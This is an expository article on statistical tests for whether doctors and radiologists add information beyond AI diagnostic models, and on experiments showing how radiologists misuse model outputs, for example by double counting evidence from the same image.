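Raghu and colleagues trained programs to predict errors so that they could find the photographs that doctors read better than the model. Another method compares patients for whom the model gives the same answer. If a doctor can tell which of them is ill, the doctor is using something that the model isn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and tried it on emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel.

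### Identical patients, different decisions

Emergency physicians have to decide which of these patients to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score combines nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines say that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. A physician may know something else that matters, such as that the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include blood thinners, and the hospital's records may not mention them.

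The test checks whether the physician's decision reveals anything about the outcome once the nine facts are known. It works as follows:

1. Pair up patients who have the same nine facts.
2. In each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' decisions, and leave their outcomes alone.
3. Count how many decisions now disagree with the outcomes.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

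If physicians used only the nine facts and otherwise decided at random, chance would determine which of two patients with the same nine facts they admitted. Swapping the two decisions would then help as often as it hurt.

Alur and colleagues used the records of 3,617 patients at three hospitals. They counted a patient as having needed admission if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days. About 42% met this definition.

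| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A simple threshold on the score was more accurate than the physicians, but the physicians knew something that the score did not capture. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair changed the number of errors in only 44 pairs, because in the rest both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The swap increased errors in 42 of those 44 pairs, compared with about 22 if the physicians had been guessing. No model that uses only these nine facts could therefore reproduce everything the physicians knew.

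Urgent treatment mostly happens in hospital, so admitting a patient may itself make the patient more likely to count as having needed admission. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist decides on the treatment, and that their definition of needing admission includes patients who had to return. Both points reduce the problem but probably don't remove it. Nine facts are also very few, and physicians might have less to add to a model with access to the full record.

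The test requires patients whose inputs match or nearly match. No two chest X-rays are identical, so images require a looser definition of a match.

### Groups that no model can sort

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, define sameness by what the available models can do. Let *X* be a patient's X-ray, let *Y* be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and let *F* be a class of models, each of which turns an X-ray into a number *f*(*X*) between 0 and 1. A group of patients *S* is α-indistinguishable if

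|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* in *S*)| ≤ α for every model *f* in *F*

The covariance is positive when a model tends to give higher numbers to the ill patients in the group than to the healthy ones. It is zero when the model gives everyone in the group the same number. If α is small, the models can hardly distinguish the ill members from the healthy ones, though their predictions may reflect that most of the group is ill. A division of all patients into such groups is called a multicalibrated partition.

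The easiest way to find these groups is to put together patients who get nearly the same output from each model. If no model's outputs vary by more than 4α within a group, the group is α-indistinguishable. This works for a short list of models. For an infinite class, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, Alur and colleagues use boosting, which improves a predictor until no member of the class can reduce its error much within any group.

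The choice of *F* affects how to interpret an expert's success. If *F* contains a few models trained on poor data, an expert may beat them just by reading the image well. An expert who succeeds when *F* contains every model that anyone could feasibly build from the image probably has side information. The method detects both kinds of advantage but can't distinguish between them.

Once the groups exist, the expert's answer Ŷ can improve the prediction. In each group *k*, one fits a straight line, γₖ + βₖŶ, that predicts the disease from the expert's answer alone. If the answers are unrelated to the disease in that group, βₖ is zero and the expert has no influence. The main theorem holds for every group and every model *f* in *F*:

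E[(*Y* − γₖ − βₖŶ)²] + 4 Cov(*Y*, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] + 2α

where the averages and covariances are taken within the group. The line's squared error is lower than that of any model in the class by at least four times the squared covariance, give or take 2α.

### Where the factor of four comes from

The proof compares the expert and the models with a baseline that predicts the group's average *Y* for everyone. The baseline's mean squared error is the variance of *Y*.

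1. By a standard fact about linear regression, using the expert's answer lowers this error by exactly Cov(*Y*, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ).
2. The expert's answers lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4. For yes-or-no answers with a share *q* of yeses, the variance is *q*(1 − *q*), which peaks at 1/4 when *q* is one half. Dividing by a number no larger than 1/4 is the same as multiplying by at least 4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(*Y*, Ŷ)².
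3. No model in the class can do much better than the group's average. A model's squared error is Var(*Y*) + Var(*f*) − 2 Cov(*Y*, *f*) + (E[*Y*] − E[*f*])². The second and fourth terms cannot be negative and the covariance is at most α, so the error is at least Var(*Y*) − 2α.

Combining the second and third steps gives the theorem. Four is the worst case and occurs when an expert says yes exactly half the time. For the same covariance, an expert who mostly gives the same answer improves the prediction by more.

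A second theorem shows that if, for a given group, some yes-or-no model in *F* could account for all the information the expert's answers contain about the disease, the covariance between the answers and the disease would be at most √(α/2). A larger covariance means that no such model can do so.

### The 148 patients whom every model called positive

Alur, Raghavan and Shah applied this to the CheXpert test set of 500 X-rays, using eight models trained on CheXpert from the leaderboard of a public competition. As in the study by Irvin and colleagues, a panel of five radiologists set the reference standard against which three others were judged. All three had beaten the model in that earlier study on atelectasis, but their overall performance on atelectasis was statistically indistinguishable from that of these eight models.

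The researchers converted the output of each of the eight models to a yes or no for atelectasis, then sorted the X-rays into two groups by their eight results. In one group of 148 patients, 30% of the total, all eight results were yes. In the other, the results were mostly no but often differed between models.

For the 148, α is zero because every model gave every patient the same answer. For the other group, Alur and colleagues give an α of 0.46. The covariance of two quantities between 0 and 1 never exceeds 0.25, so an α of 0.46 excludes no possible covariance, and the theorem guarantees no improvement for this group. In that group, the radiologists did about as well as all but one of the models.

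Among the 148, all three radiologists had a significantly higher Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) than the models. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had atelectasis and 42 did not, and that Radiologist 1 answered as follows:

| | Atelectasis | No atelectasis |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1: yes | 89 | 24 |
| Radiologist 1: no | 17 | 18 |

Radiologist 1 cleared 18 of the models' 42 false alarms but missed 17 patients the models had correctly flagged. So Radiologist 1 was right about 107 of the 148 patients, compared with 106 for the models.

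Whether this counts as beating the models depends on the measure. Accuracy rises by one correctly classified patient. The MCC rises from 0 to 0.28, but the models' MCC had to be 0 because the researchers had selected patients who all got the same answer from every model. F1 falls from 0.83 to 0.81.

Radiologist 1 could partly separate healthy patients from ill ones in a group where the models' answers could not separate them at all. Of the 35 patients to whom Radiologist 1 said no, 18 were healthy and 17 were ill. Saying no to 35 patients at random would have cleared about 10 healthy patients and missed about 25 ill ones. A result as good as Radiologist 1's would be very unlikely by luck (p ≈ 0.0005 on a chi-squared test).

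The theorem puts a number on this. The covariance between Radiologist 1's answers and the reference standard is

(89 × 18 − 24 × 17) / 148² = 0.055

and four times its square is 0.012. That is the guaranteed reduction in squared error. The actual errors show where the improvement comes from:

| Prediction for the 148 patients | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 100% for everyone (the models' yes) | 0.284 |
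| Radiologist 1's own answers, as 100% or 0% | 0.277 |
| 72% for everyone (the group's average) | 0.203 |
| 79% if Radiologist 1 said yes, 49% if no | 0.187 |

The last row shows the straight line from the theorem. It beats the models by 0.097, but 0.081 of that comes from replacing "certainly ill" with "72% likely to be ill", which doesn't require a radiologist. The radiologist's answers contribute the remaining 0.016, slightly more than the guaranteed 0.012. They reduce the error left after the replacement by about 8%.

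The last row also explains why accuracy changes so little. Even after Radiologist 1 says no, the chance of atelectasis is 49%. Overruling the models in these 35 cases avoids 18 false alarms but adds 17 misses, so it's worth doing only if a miss is at most about 6% worse than a false alarm. Most doctors would probably consider the difference larger, although mild atelectasis is often harmless.

### What were the radiologists using?

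The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage over the model did not come from other information about the patients. Alur and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that doctors who could also examine the patient might add more. That is plausible, but this experiment provides no evidence for it.

The advantage must therefore come from the image or from the way the study scored the answers. The training data may be one cause, because all eight models learned from the same CheXpert labels, which are often uncertain for atelectasis. Models trained on the same data can easily make the same mistakes, so a group of cases on which all eight agree is a good place to look for those mistakes.

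The three readers' apparent advantage may also come from the reference standard, because they may share the panel's habits. If the readers and the panel both used a stricter definition of atelectasis than was used in the reports that supplied the training labels, the readers would be scored as correct when they cleared patients whom the models had flagged, even if they were no better at finding collapsed lung.

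The largest doubt arises because each model's original scores were reduced to yes-or-no answers, so an X-ray scored just above the threshold counts the same as one scored near the maximum. The scores might well separate many of the 42 healthy patients from the 106 ill ones. A yes-or-no reader with Radiologist 1's sensitivity of 84% and specificity of 43% has an AUC of about 0.63, so a model whose scores ranked these 148 patients better than that would probably be at least as useful as the radiologist. Raising the models' threshold might also clear as many false alarms as the radiologist, without anyone rereading the X-rays.

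The theorem would be much weaker with the original scores. Suppose a model's scores for the 148 ran from 0.5 to 1. The rule based on the spread of the outputs would then give an α of 0.125, and the allowance of 2α would be 0.25, about 20 times the guaranteed gain of 0.012. For the rule to guarantee any gain from Radiologist 1, each model's scores would have to lie within about 2.4 percentage points of one another. (The true covariance could be small even if the scores were spread out, but someone would have to measure it.)

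The class *F* was also tiny, with only eight fixed models. In a second experiment, Alur and colleagues used a much richer class on a task outside medicine, in which people looked at photographs of teams and judged whether each team had solved an escape-room puzzle. They grouped the photographs so that no shallow decision tree could do much to distinguish successful teams from unsuccessful ones within a group, and people's guesses still carried information about which teams had succeeded. But the trees used a list of features, such as the number of people and whether they were smiling, while the people saw the whole photograph. The experiment shows that the method can handle a large class, but it is weak evidence of how radiologists would do against a larger class of image models.

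The researchers repeated the X-ray analysis for the other four findings:

- For pleural effusion and consolidation, the pattern was the same as for atelectasis. The radiologists did not beat the models on average, but at least two of the three did better on a sizeable minority of patients.
- For cardiomegaly and pulmonary oedema, the results looked similar, but there was too little data for a firm conclusion.

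These comparisons share the panel, the readers and the yes-or-no answers, so they do not resolve the doubts about atelectasis.

### Blood tests in place of votes

A reference standard set without radiologists would at least remove the problem of shared habits. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared models with radiologists' reports from MIMIC-CXR, using two blood tests as the reference standard. NT-proBNP rises when the heart is under strain, and troponin rises when heart muscle is damaged. They counted patients whose results exceeded limits for their age as having cardiac dysfunction.

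Their framework measures what a piece of information would be worth to an ideal forecaster. Let *R*(*D*) be the best average payoff that the forecaster could reach by knowing only the decisions *D*, for example the radiologists' reports. The added value of a second source *V*, such as a model's prediction, is

*R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

and one can swap the roles to find out what the reports add to the model. For a forecast *d* and an outcome *y* of 0 or 1, the payoff was 1 − (*d* − *y*)². The added value is therefore a reduction in squared error, the same quantity as in the theorem. By this measure, Radiologist 1's answers were worth 0.016 among the 148 patients.

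Guo and colleagues trained five networks on 12,228 X-rays and tested them on another 12,229. The networks' AUCs were all close to 0.77. Each network added information beyond what was in the reports, amounting to at least 20% of the total available from the reports and all five networks together. The reports also added information beyond what each network provided.

The second result is more interesting here, because a shared idea of what a disease looks like can't produce agreement with a blood test. Unlike the CheXpert readers, the radiologists who wrote these reports had access to the patients' histories and earlier images, so side information could have contributed. But some of them may have seen the blood results before writing the report, or known why the doctor had ordered the tests, and either could have made their reports better predictors of the results.

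The first result probably overstates the models' advantage. Software reduced each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", discarding what the radiologist wrote about how severe the signs were or where they appeared. The networks had been trained to predict these blood tests and could give any probability, while the radiologists had never been asked to predict them. Some of the information the networks seemed to add may already have been in the full reports.

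The outcome also isn't a chest X-ray finding. A heart attack can raise troponin without changing the X-ray. The study included only patients who had the blood tests, so their doctors presumably suspected heart trouble. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical method. Guo and colleagues estimated the total value of the available information with three methods and got results from 0.076 to 0.108.

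These figures are averages over all the test images. They suggest that reports and models each contain information the other lacks, but they don't show which patients this is true for. The framework has a version for single cases, which measures how much one prediction would add to what people already know, but Guo and colleagues tried it on house prices, not X-rays.

### Knowing more without changing the decision

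A radiologist can add information about a patient without changing the right decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) therefore argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that tests like those of Alur and colleagues measure the wrong thing. A hospital wants to find the cases in which asking a radiologist would change what it does.

Suppose a doctor acts on a finding whenever its probability exceeds a threshold. The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of error:

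threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 1/2 if both errors are equally bad, 1/6 if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and 5/6 if a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss.

Among the 148 patients, the probability of atelectasis is 72% before Radiologist 1 answers and either 79% or 49% afterward. The answer can therefore change the doctor's decision only if the threshold for acting is between 49% and 79%. The doctor should act on every patient if the threshold is 1/6, and on none if it is 5/6.

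Shah and colleagues define boundary regret as what a doctor would lose by sticking to the model's decision after hearing the radiologist's answer. They prove that its average equals the value of asking the radiologist. With a threshold of 1/2, the model's decision is yes and Radiologist 1 says no for 35 of the 148 patients. Sticking to yes is right for 48.6% of these patients, while switching to no is right for 51.4%. The average loss over all 148 patients is 1/148, which matches the one extra correct answer found earlier.

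They also tested the idea on the 500 CheXpert X-rays, this time using a model's probabilities instead of only its yes-or-no answers. They tested each of five radiologists on each of five findings, using the other four radiologists' vote as the reference standard. Across these 25 combinations, adding the radiologist's answer to the model's probabilities reduced the log-loss, the measure of error used to train classifiers, by 0.387 on average, which means the probability given to the correct answer rose by a factor of about 1.5.

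How much of this information could change a decision depended heavily on the costs:

| Which error is worse | Threshold | Combinations in which any answer could change a decision | Strongest disagreements that could not change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 25 of 25 | 11% |
| A miss, five times | 1/6 | 25 of 25 | 28% |
| A false alarm, five times | 5/6 | 7 of 25 | 97% |

The last column covers the 10% of cases on which the radiologist and the model disagreed most. With the highest threshold, almost none of these cases were worth sending to a radiologist, although one might expect them to be the best ones to send.

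This experiment partly answers the objection about yes-or-no outputs, since radiologists added information to a model's full probabilities. But the model was weak. When the errors were equally bad, having a radiologist's answer for a random half of the cases raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Having it for all of them would have raised accuracy by about 40, so the model alone can't have been right much more than 60% of the time. As with the 148 patients, part of the gain may also have come from correcting the model's probabilities rather than from the radiologists. Shah and colleagues had adjusted the model's confidence, but that adjustment can't fix a model that predicts yes too often, while the regression that added the radiologist's answer probably could.

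The same data allow a direct comparison of ways to choose cases. With equally bad errors and enough time for a radiologist to read 10% of the X-rays, accuracy rose by these amounts:

| How the cases were chosen | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest expected boundary regret | 8.8 |
| Model's probability closest to the threshold | 7.4 |
| Most information expected from the radiologist | 4.6 |
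| At random | 3.9 |

Choosing the cases where the radiologist was expected to add the most information was barely better than choosing at random. Choosing the cases closest to the threshold worked much better and requires no data about radiologists. When a miss was five times as bad as a false alarm, this rule did almost as well as boundary regret. Both rules also beat a classifier trained to decide when to defer to the radiologist, although a stronger version of that classifier narrowed the gap.

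## Do radiologists read better when they see the model's answer?

With most of the AI products that the FDA has approved to support diagnosis, the radiologist still reads every X-ray and also sees the model's answer. Studies disagree on whether this extra information reduces errors. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 radiologists, more than earlier experiments had recruited, and found no improvement on average. Other studies did find an improvement, and companies that sell the software ran some of them.

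### The experiment

Agarwal and colleagues hired most of their radiologists through companies that read X-rays remotely for US hospitals. The rest worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. About 60% of all the participants had used AI tools before, and as a group they were as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who had originally reported the same X-rays.

The X-rays came from 324 Stanford patients who had no earlier X-rays. The radiologists read some X-rays with nothing else, some with the patient's history, some with the model's answer, and some with both. The model, the CheXpert network of Irvin and colleagues, used only the image and gave a probability for each finding. Before they started, the radiologists learned how accurate the model was, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to correctly answer questions about the instructions.

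For each finding, the radiologists used a slider to give a probability, then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality (anything wrong with the heart or the middle of the chest).

It is most precise to compare the same radiologist on the same patient with and without the model, but the radiologist may remember the patient. The researchers therefore used three designs with different weaknesses:

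| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each of the four conditions | Nobody reads the same patient twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart | Radiologists may remember earlier answers |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the model, then with it | A second look may help by itself |

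Remembering earlier sessions probably had little effect on the radiologists' answers. In the second design, their estimates moved towards the model's probability when they could see it, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session for the same patient.

The five chest radiologists on the reference panel saw the X-ray and the patient's history but not the model's answer. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. A reader's error was the difference between the reader's probability and the right answer, so giving 30% for a patient without the finding was an error of 0.30.

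### History helped and the model did not

The model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. The best possible formula for combining its probability with the radiologist's reached 0.88, so together they could have done a little better than the model alone.

Without the patient's history or the model's answer, the radiologists' average error was 0.226. Seeing the history lowered it by 0.009, or 4.0%. Seeing the model's answer raised it by 0.003, a change small enough to be due to chance. The radiologists did take the model's answer into account, since their probabilities were on average 18% closer to the model's when they could see it. They also took about 4% longer per patient.

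Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other reference standards and describe the results as robust. No standard shows the model helping much, but the details change a good deal:

| Reference standard | Radiologists the model beat | Effect of history on error | Effect of model's answer on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's average, turned into yes or no | 78% | −0.009 | +0.003 |
| Panel's average, left as a probability | not applicable | −0.007 | −0.006 |
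| Only cases where the panel's average was clearly above or below 50% | 61% | −0.004 | +0.007 |
| Other participants who had the history | 43% | −0.014 | +0.008 |
| Other participants who had only the X-ray | 48% | +0.003 | +0.019 |

The standard errors are 0.003 to 0.004, so chance could explain the smaller effects.

Clinical history helped most when the panel that set the reference standard had also seen it, and did not help when the panel had seen only the X-ray. Part of the measured benefit may therefore be agreement between people who had read the same notes. A panel that knows about a patient's fever is probably right more often, so this agreement is not necessarily a flaw. But a 4% reduction is not firm evidence that information beyond the X-ray gives radiologists a large advantage on these findings.

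The last two rows are biased against the model. If the reference standard comes from participants who did not see the model's answer, a reader's score falls when they move towards that answer and away from the participants' answers, even when the model is right.

Gains and losses also cancel out in the average. Radiologists who saw the model's probability made smaller errors when it was below 20% and larger errors when it was in the middle of the range. Seeing the model's answer made radiologists more accurate if they had been unsure without it, but less accurate if they had been confident that the finding was absent.

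### Counting the same shadow twice

More information never makes an ideal reasoner worse on average, so the radiologists must have combined the information wrongly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues used an equation based on Bayes' rule:

log(odds with the model) = *b* · log(LR of the model's answer) + *d* · log(odds without the model)

The odds without the model are the radiologist's estimate from the X-ray and any history. LR is again the likelihood ratio. An ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1, so the equation becomes the multiplication of odds used earlier for the patients with fever and swollen ankles.

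A radiologist whose *b* is smaller than *d* gives the model too little weight relative to their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. If *b* is larger than *d*, the radiologist gives the model too much weight, which is automation bias.

An ideal reader must also use the right likelihood ratio. The model and the radiologist use the same X-ray, so the radiologist has already taken into account much of the information in the model's output. The correct ratio therefore compares how likely that output is in ill and healthy patients who look the same to the radiologist. Using the ratio for patients in general treats the model's output as separate evidence, an error called signal dependence neglect.

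Automation neglect by itself is fairly harmless. A radiologist who gives full weight to their own reading (*d* = 1) and too little to the model adjusts their assessment in the right direction but not far enough. If this smaller adjustment changes a yes to a no, the full adjustment would have done so too. Signal dependence neglect, however, can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

#### An example with one shadow

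In this invented example, 20% of patients have an airspace opacity, so the starting odds are 0.25, and a radiologist reports an opacity when its probability is above 50%. One patient has a faint shadow where a rib crosses a blood vessel. Shadows like it are three times as common in patients with an opacity as in those without, so the odds rise to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 43%. The radiologist correctly reports no opacity.

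The model has detected only the same shadow and also gives 43%, so its answer adds no information for this radiologist. But 43% is well above the 20% for an average patient, so anyone who treats the answer as separate evidence will give it a likelihood ratio of 3 (odds of 0.75 divided by odds of 0.25).

| How the radiologist uses the model's 43% | Odds | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises that it contains nothing new | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 43% | No |
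| Treats it as separate evidence | 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 | 69% | Yes |
| Treats it as separate evidence but gives it little weight (*b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88) | 0.75^0.88 × 3^0.26 = 1.03 | 51% | Yes |

The radiologist has counted the same shadow twice as evidence and calls a healthy patient ill. Of 100 patients with such a shadow, 43 have an opacity. A radiologist who changes the answer from no to yes for all 100 corrects 43 answers and introduces 57 errors.

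#### What the radiologists did

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights in the last row from the second and third designs, which let them compare a radiologist's probabilities for the same patient with and without the model. A *b* of 0.26 is very low. If a model's answer multiplies the odds of a finding by 10, radiologists treat it as multiplying them by 10^0.26, or about 1.8.

The researchers also tested versions of the equation in which radiologists allow for the overlap between the model's evidence and their own. These versions fitted the data far worse, scoring 29 and 32 on a measure of misfit, compared with 3 for the version in which radiologists count the overlap twice.

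Double counting explains why the model's uncertain answers did the most harm. On average, the panel found each of the two main findings in about 15% of patients. A prediction of 30% is twice that, so it looks like evidence for the finding, but if the model's probabilities are accurate, most patients with that prediction don't have the finding. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own estimates, while an ideal reader would have lowered them.

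The researchers then sorted the readings by what double counting should do to each. If it explains the losses, errors should fall in the first group in this table and rise in the last:

| Predicted effect of double counting | Share of readings | Actual change in error | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
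| Moves the radiologist the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the radiologist the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Weighted by their shares, the actual changes add up to +0.002, close to the overall effect. The changes for an ideal reader add up to −0.077, about a third of the radiologists' usual error. The ideal figure probably overstates how much radiologists could gain by using the model better. The researchers estimated the ideal probabilities with a program that had learned from the panel's answers and knew which radiologist had made each reading. The program could therefore also correct a radiologist who habitually gave probabilities that were too high, which can be done without the model's answer.

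The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the evidence for double counting. After Agarwal and colleagues adjusted each radiologist's own probabilities to match how often the findings were present, the weight on the model (*b*) rose to 0.60 and the weight on the radiologist's own reading (*d*) fell to 0.64. By this estimate, radiologists weighted the two almost equally. The version with double counting still fitted best by a wide margin.

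The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the model was confident that a finding was absent. This doesn't fit the simpler explanation that they report whichever probability is higher, theirs or the model's, perhaps for fear of being sued for a miss, because that rule could never lower a probability.

### When to keep the answer from the radiologist

If radiologists misuse the model's answer, a hospital might do better by sometimes withholding it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide cases among the model alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the model's answer. They assigned each case based only on the probability the model gives.

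The calculation requires a price for time and for errors. A radiologist's reading costs about $10, roughly what the researchers paid, and the model's costs nothing. The radiologists' follow-up recommendations implied that the typical reader considers a missed finding twice as bad as a false alarm. The dollar cost of a miss is unknown, so the researchers repeated the calculation for a wide range of values.

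For airspace opacity, the model should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As misses become more expensive, the share of cases that goes to radiologists rises to at most 51%. Radiologists should read most of those cases without seeing the model's answer.

When the model was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists read better if they saw its answer, but the model alone did better than they did with its help. When the model was unsure, radiologists did better than the model, and they read worse if they saw its answer. A radiologist using the model is therefore the best choice in only a few cases.

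With ideal readers, the division of cases would be very different. They would see the model's answer in most cases when misses are expensive. But even if a miss cost $10,000, the model would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist's information would not change the decision. Shah and colleagues describe this situation, in which an expert adds knowledge but does not affect what the hospital does.

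The division with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 per patient compared with having a radiologist read every X-ray, because the model handles 49% of the cases by itself. This saving is hard to achieve in practice because the calculation covers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist checks an X-ray for many. If the model rules out an airspace opacity but someone still has to look for a fracture or a pneumothorax, the hospital saves little time. Radiologists might also change how they read once they know they receive only the cases that are difficult for the model.

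### Which radiologists benefit?

About 48% of the radiologists in the experiment did better with the model, so a hospital might want to offer it only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify these radiologists. Their analysis covered the 140 radiologists in the first two designs who met the study's criteria, and all 15 findings for which the model gave a probability.

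The effect of seeing the model's answers varied by radiologist, from a 1.4-point reduction in average error to a 1.3-point increase on a scale from 0 to 100. This is a sizeable range, since their errors without help ran from 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging, and earlier use of AI tools did not predict who would gain, either separately or combined.

Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from the model either. A simple analysis shows a strong link between low skill and large gains, but the link disappeared when Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the gain on another. The simple analysis can mislead because a radiologist who has a bad day when reading without the model will look weak, and will also seem to improve with the model just because the next day is likely to be more typical.

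How wrong the model was mattered far more than who was reading:

| Distance between the model's probability and the panel's | Change in the radiologists' error, in points |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | −0.7 |
| 20 to 40 | +1.5 |
| 40 to 60 | +3.6 |
| 60 to 80 | +6.6 |
| Over 80 | +16.8 |

The last row covers only 371 readings, while the first covers more than 176,000. The pattern held for about half the findings but reversed for bacterial pneumonia and consolidation, and it is unclear why.

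This is compatible with the finding that radiologists give the model too little weight, because even a small move towards a very wrong answer can add a large error. If the model is off by 85 points and a radiologist who was right moves a fifth of the way towards its answer, the radiologist ends up off by 17 points.

Model answers that were too high did more harm than answers that were too low by the same amount, and moderately low ones even helped. Perhaps the radiologists already tended to overestimate. On the two main findings, their average probability was 23%, while the panel counted about 15% as positive, so a low number from the model would often have moved their estimates in the right direction. Yu and colleagues warn that their data cannot establish the mechanism.

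*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) analysed all 227 radiologists and partly explains who benefits from the model. It measured the gap between each radiologist's average confidence and their accuracy, so someone who is 90% sure on average and right 90% of the time has no gap. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more from the model. This makes sense, because a radiologist has to know when to doubt their own reading to use advice well. Among radiologists with a similar gap, the less accurate ones gained more.

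The effect is small. Radiologists whose confidence gap was one standard deviation smaller gained about half a percentage point more in accuracy. The link was no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration, or when Martin included only the 140 radiologists on a list supplied with Yu's code.

Average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with the model. These figures look high only because most findings are absent from most X-rays. According to the panel, the average finding on the list was present in about 6% of patients, so someone who answered no for every finding would have been right about 94% of the time.

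### Studies in which radiologists improved

In *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model on the accuracy of chest x-ray*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) report that radiologists read much more accurately with a model's help. They tested software from the Australian company Annalise.ai, trained on 821,681 images. Twenty radiologists rated 127 findings on 2,568 X-rays, once with the software and once without it, at least three months apart. Their average AUC was 0.713 without the software and 0.808 with it. With the software, they were significantly more accurate on 102 findings and less accurate on none.

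The software alone scored 0.957. Radiologists improved a lot when they used it, but they closed only about 39% of the gap between their unaided score and the software's. On these X-rays, the software alone was more accurate than radiologists using it. As in the other experiment, radiologists gained less from the model than they could have.

Annalise.ai paid for the study and employed most of the researchers, though not Oakden-Rayner, the critic of the ChestX-ray14 labels. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* (Anderson, Tarder-Stoll and colleagues, 2024) also reports an improvement. Several of its researchers worked for Imagen Technologies, which develops such software.

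The gain for pneumonia was smaller in a study published in *JAMA Network Open*. According to AuntMinnie's *AI improves chest x-ray interpretation in real-world study*, readers interpreted 497 frontal X-rays with and without AI, and two chest radiologists set the reference standard. With AI, sensitivity for pneumonia rose from 67.3% to 71.9%, or about one more case found for every 22 patients who had it.

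Some tools save time without improving accuracy. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) found that radiologists at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago finished about 15% faster when they started from a report drafted by AI. Peers who reviewed a sample of the reports found no difference in accuracy. Lemke and colleagues (2026) also found that AI made radiologists faster but not more accurate. A draft saves typing. The participants in the experiment with 227 radiologists may have slowed down because they were instead given a list of probabilities, which added to their reading.

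### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure performance. Agarwal and colleagues found no reduction in average error, but Yu and colleagues found in largely the same data that the model raised the radiologists' sensitivity by an estimated 1.9 to 11.8 percentage points. The experiment would have looked like a success if only sensitivity had been reported, but changes in specificity ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.1.

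The benefit of a gain in sensitivity depends on the mix of cases. If 6% of patients have a finding, 6 extra points of sensitivity add about 0.4 correct answers per 100 patients, and a loss of 0.4 points in specificity cancels them. If half the patients have it, the same gain adds 3 correct answers and the same loss removes only 0.2. Seah and colleagues used an enriched set, with more abnormal X-rays than a hospital would normally see. Enrichment makes a gain look more useful than it would be in routine work, although it does not change an AUC by itself. It may also change how readers behave if they notice how much disease there is.

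The measured effect also depends on the reference standard. In the experiment with 227 radiologists, changing the standard alone turned the effect of the model's answer from a 3% reduction in error into a 9% increase. A standard can also favour assisted readers. If the people who label the test X-rays use the same definitions as those who labelled the training X-rays, readers learn these definitions from the model's answers, and their scores rise even if they don't notice any more disease. This effect could be large in a study with 127 findings, many of which a radiologist would not normally mention. The software in that study may also have worked as a checklist.

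The model's strength is probably another reason. The CheXpert network, which Irvin and colleagues published in 2019, was often unsure, and its uncertain answers were the ones that did harm. A model with fewer uncertain or badly wrong answers should mislead radiologists less often. Current models may therefore help more than this experiment suggests, though a stronger model also leaves less for the radiologist to add.

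The advice also differed in form, since the CheXpert network gave only probabilities, while readers in the *JAMA Network Open* study could see heat maps that marked the suspicious area. A mark might reduce double counting, because it lets radiologists check whether the model has reacted to a shadow they have already considered and dismissed. But radiologists may benefit even without a mark. *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces on Lung Nodule and Mass Detection* (2023) tested text, a confidence score and markings on the image with the Annalise.ai software, and text alone significantly improved the detection of nodules and masses.

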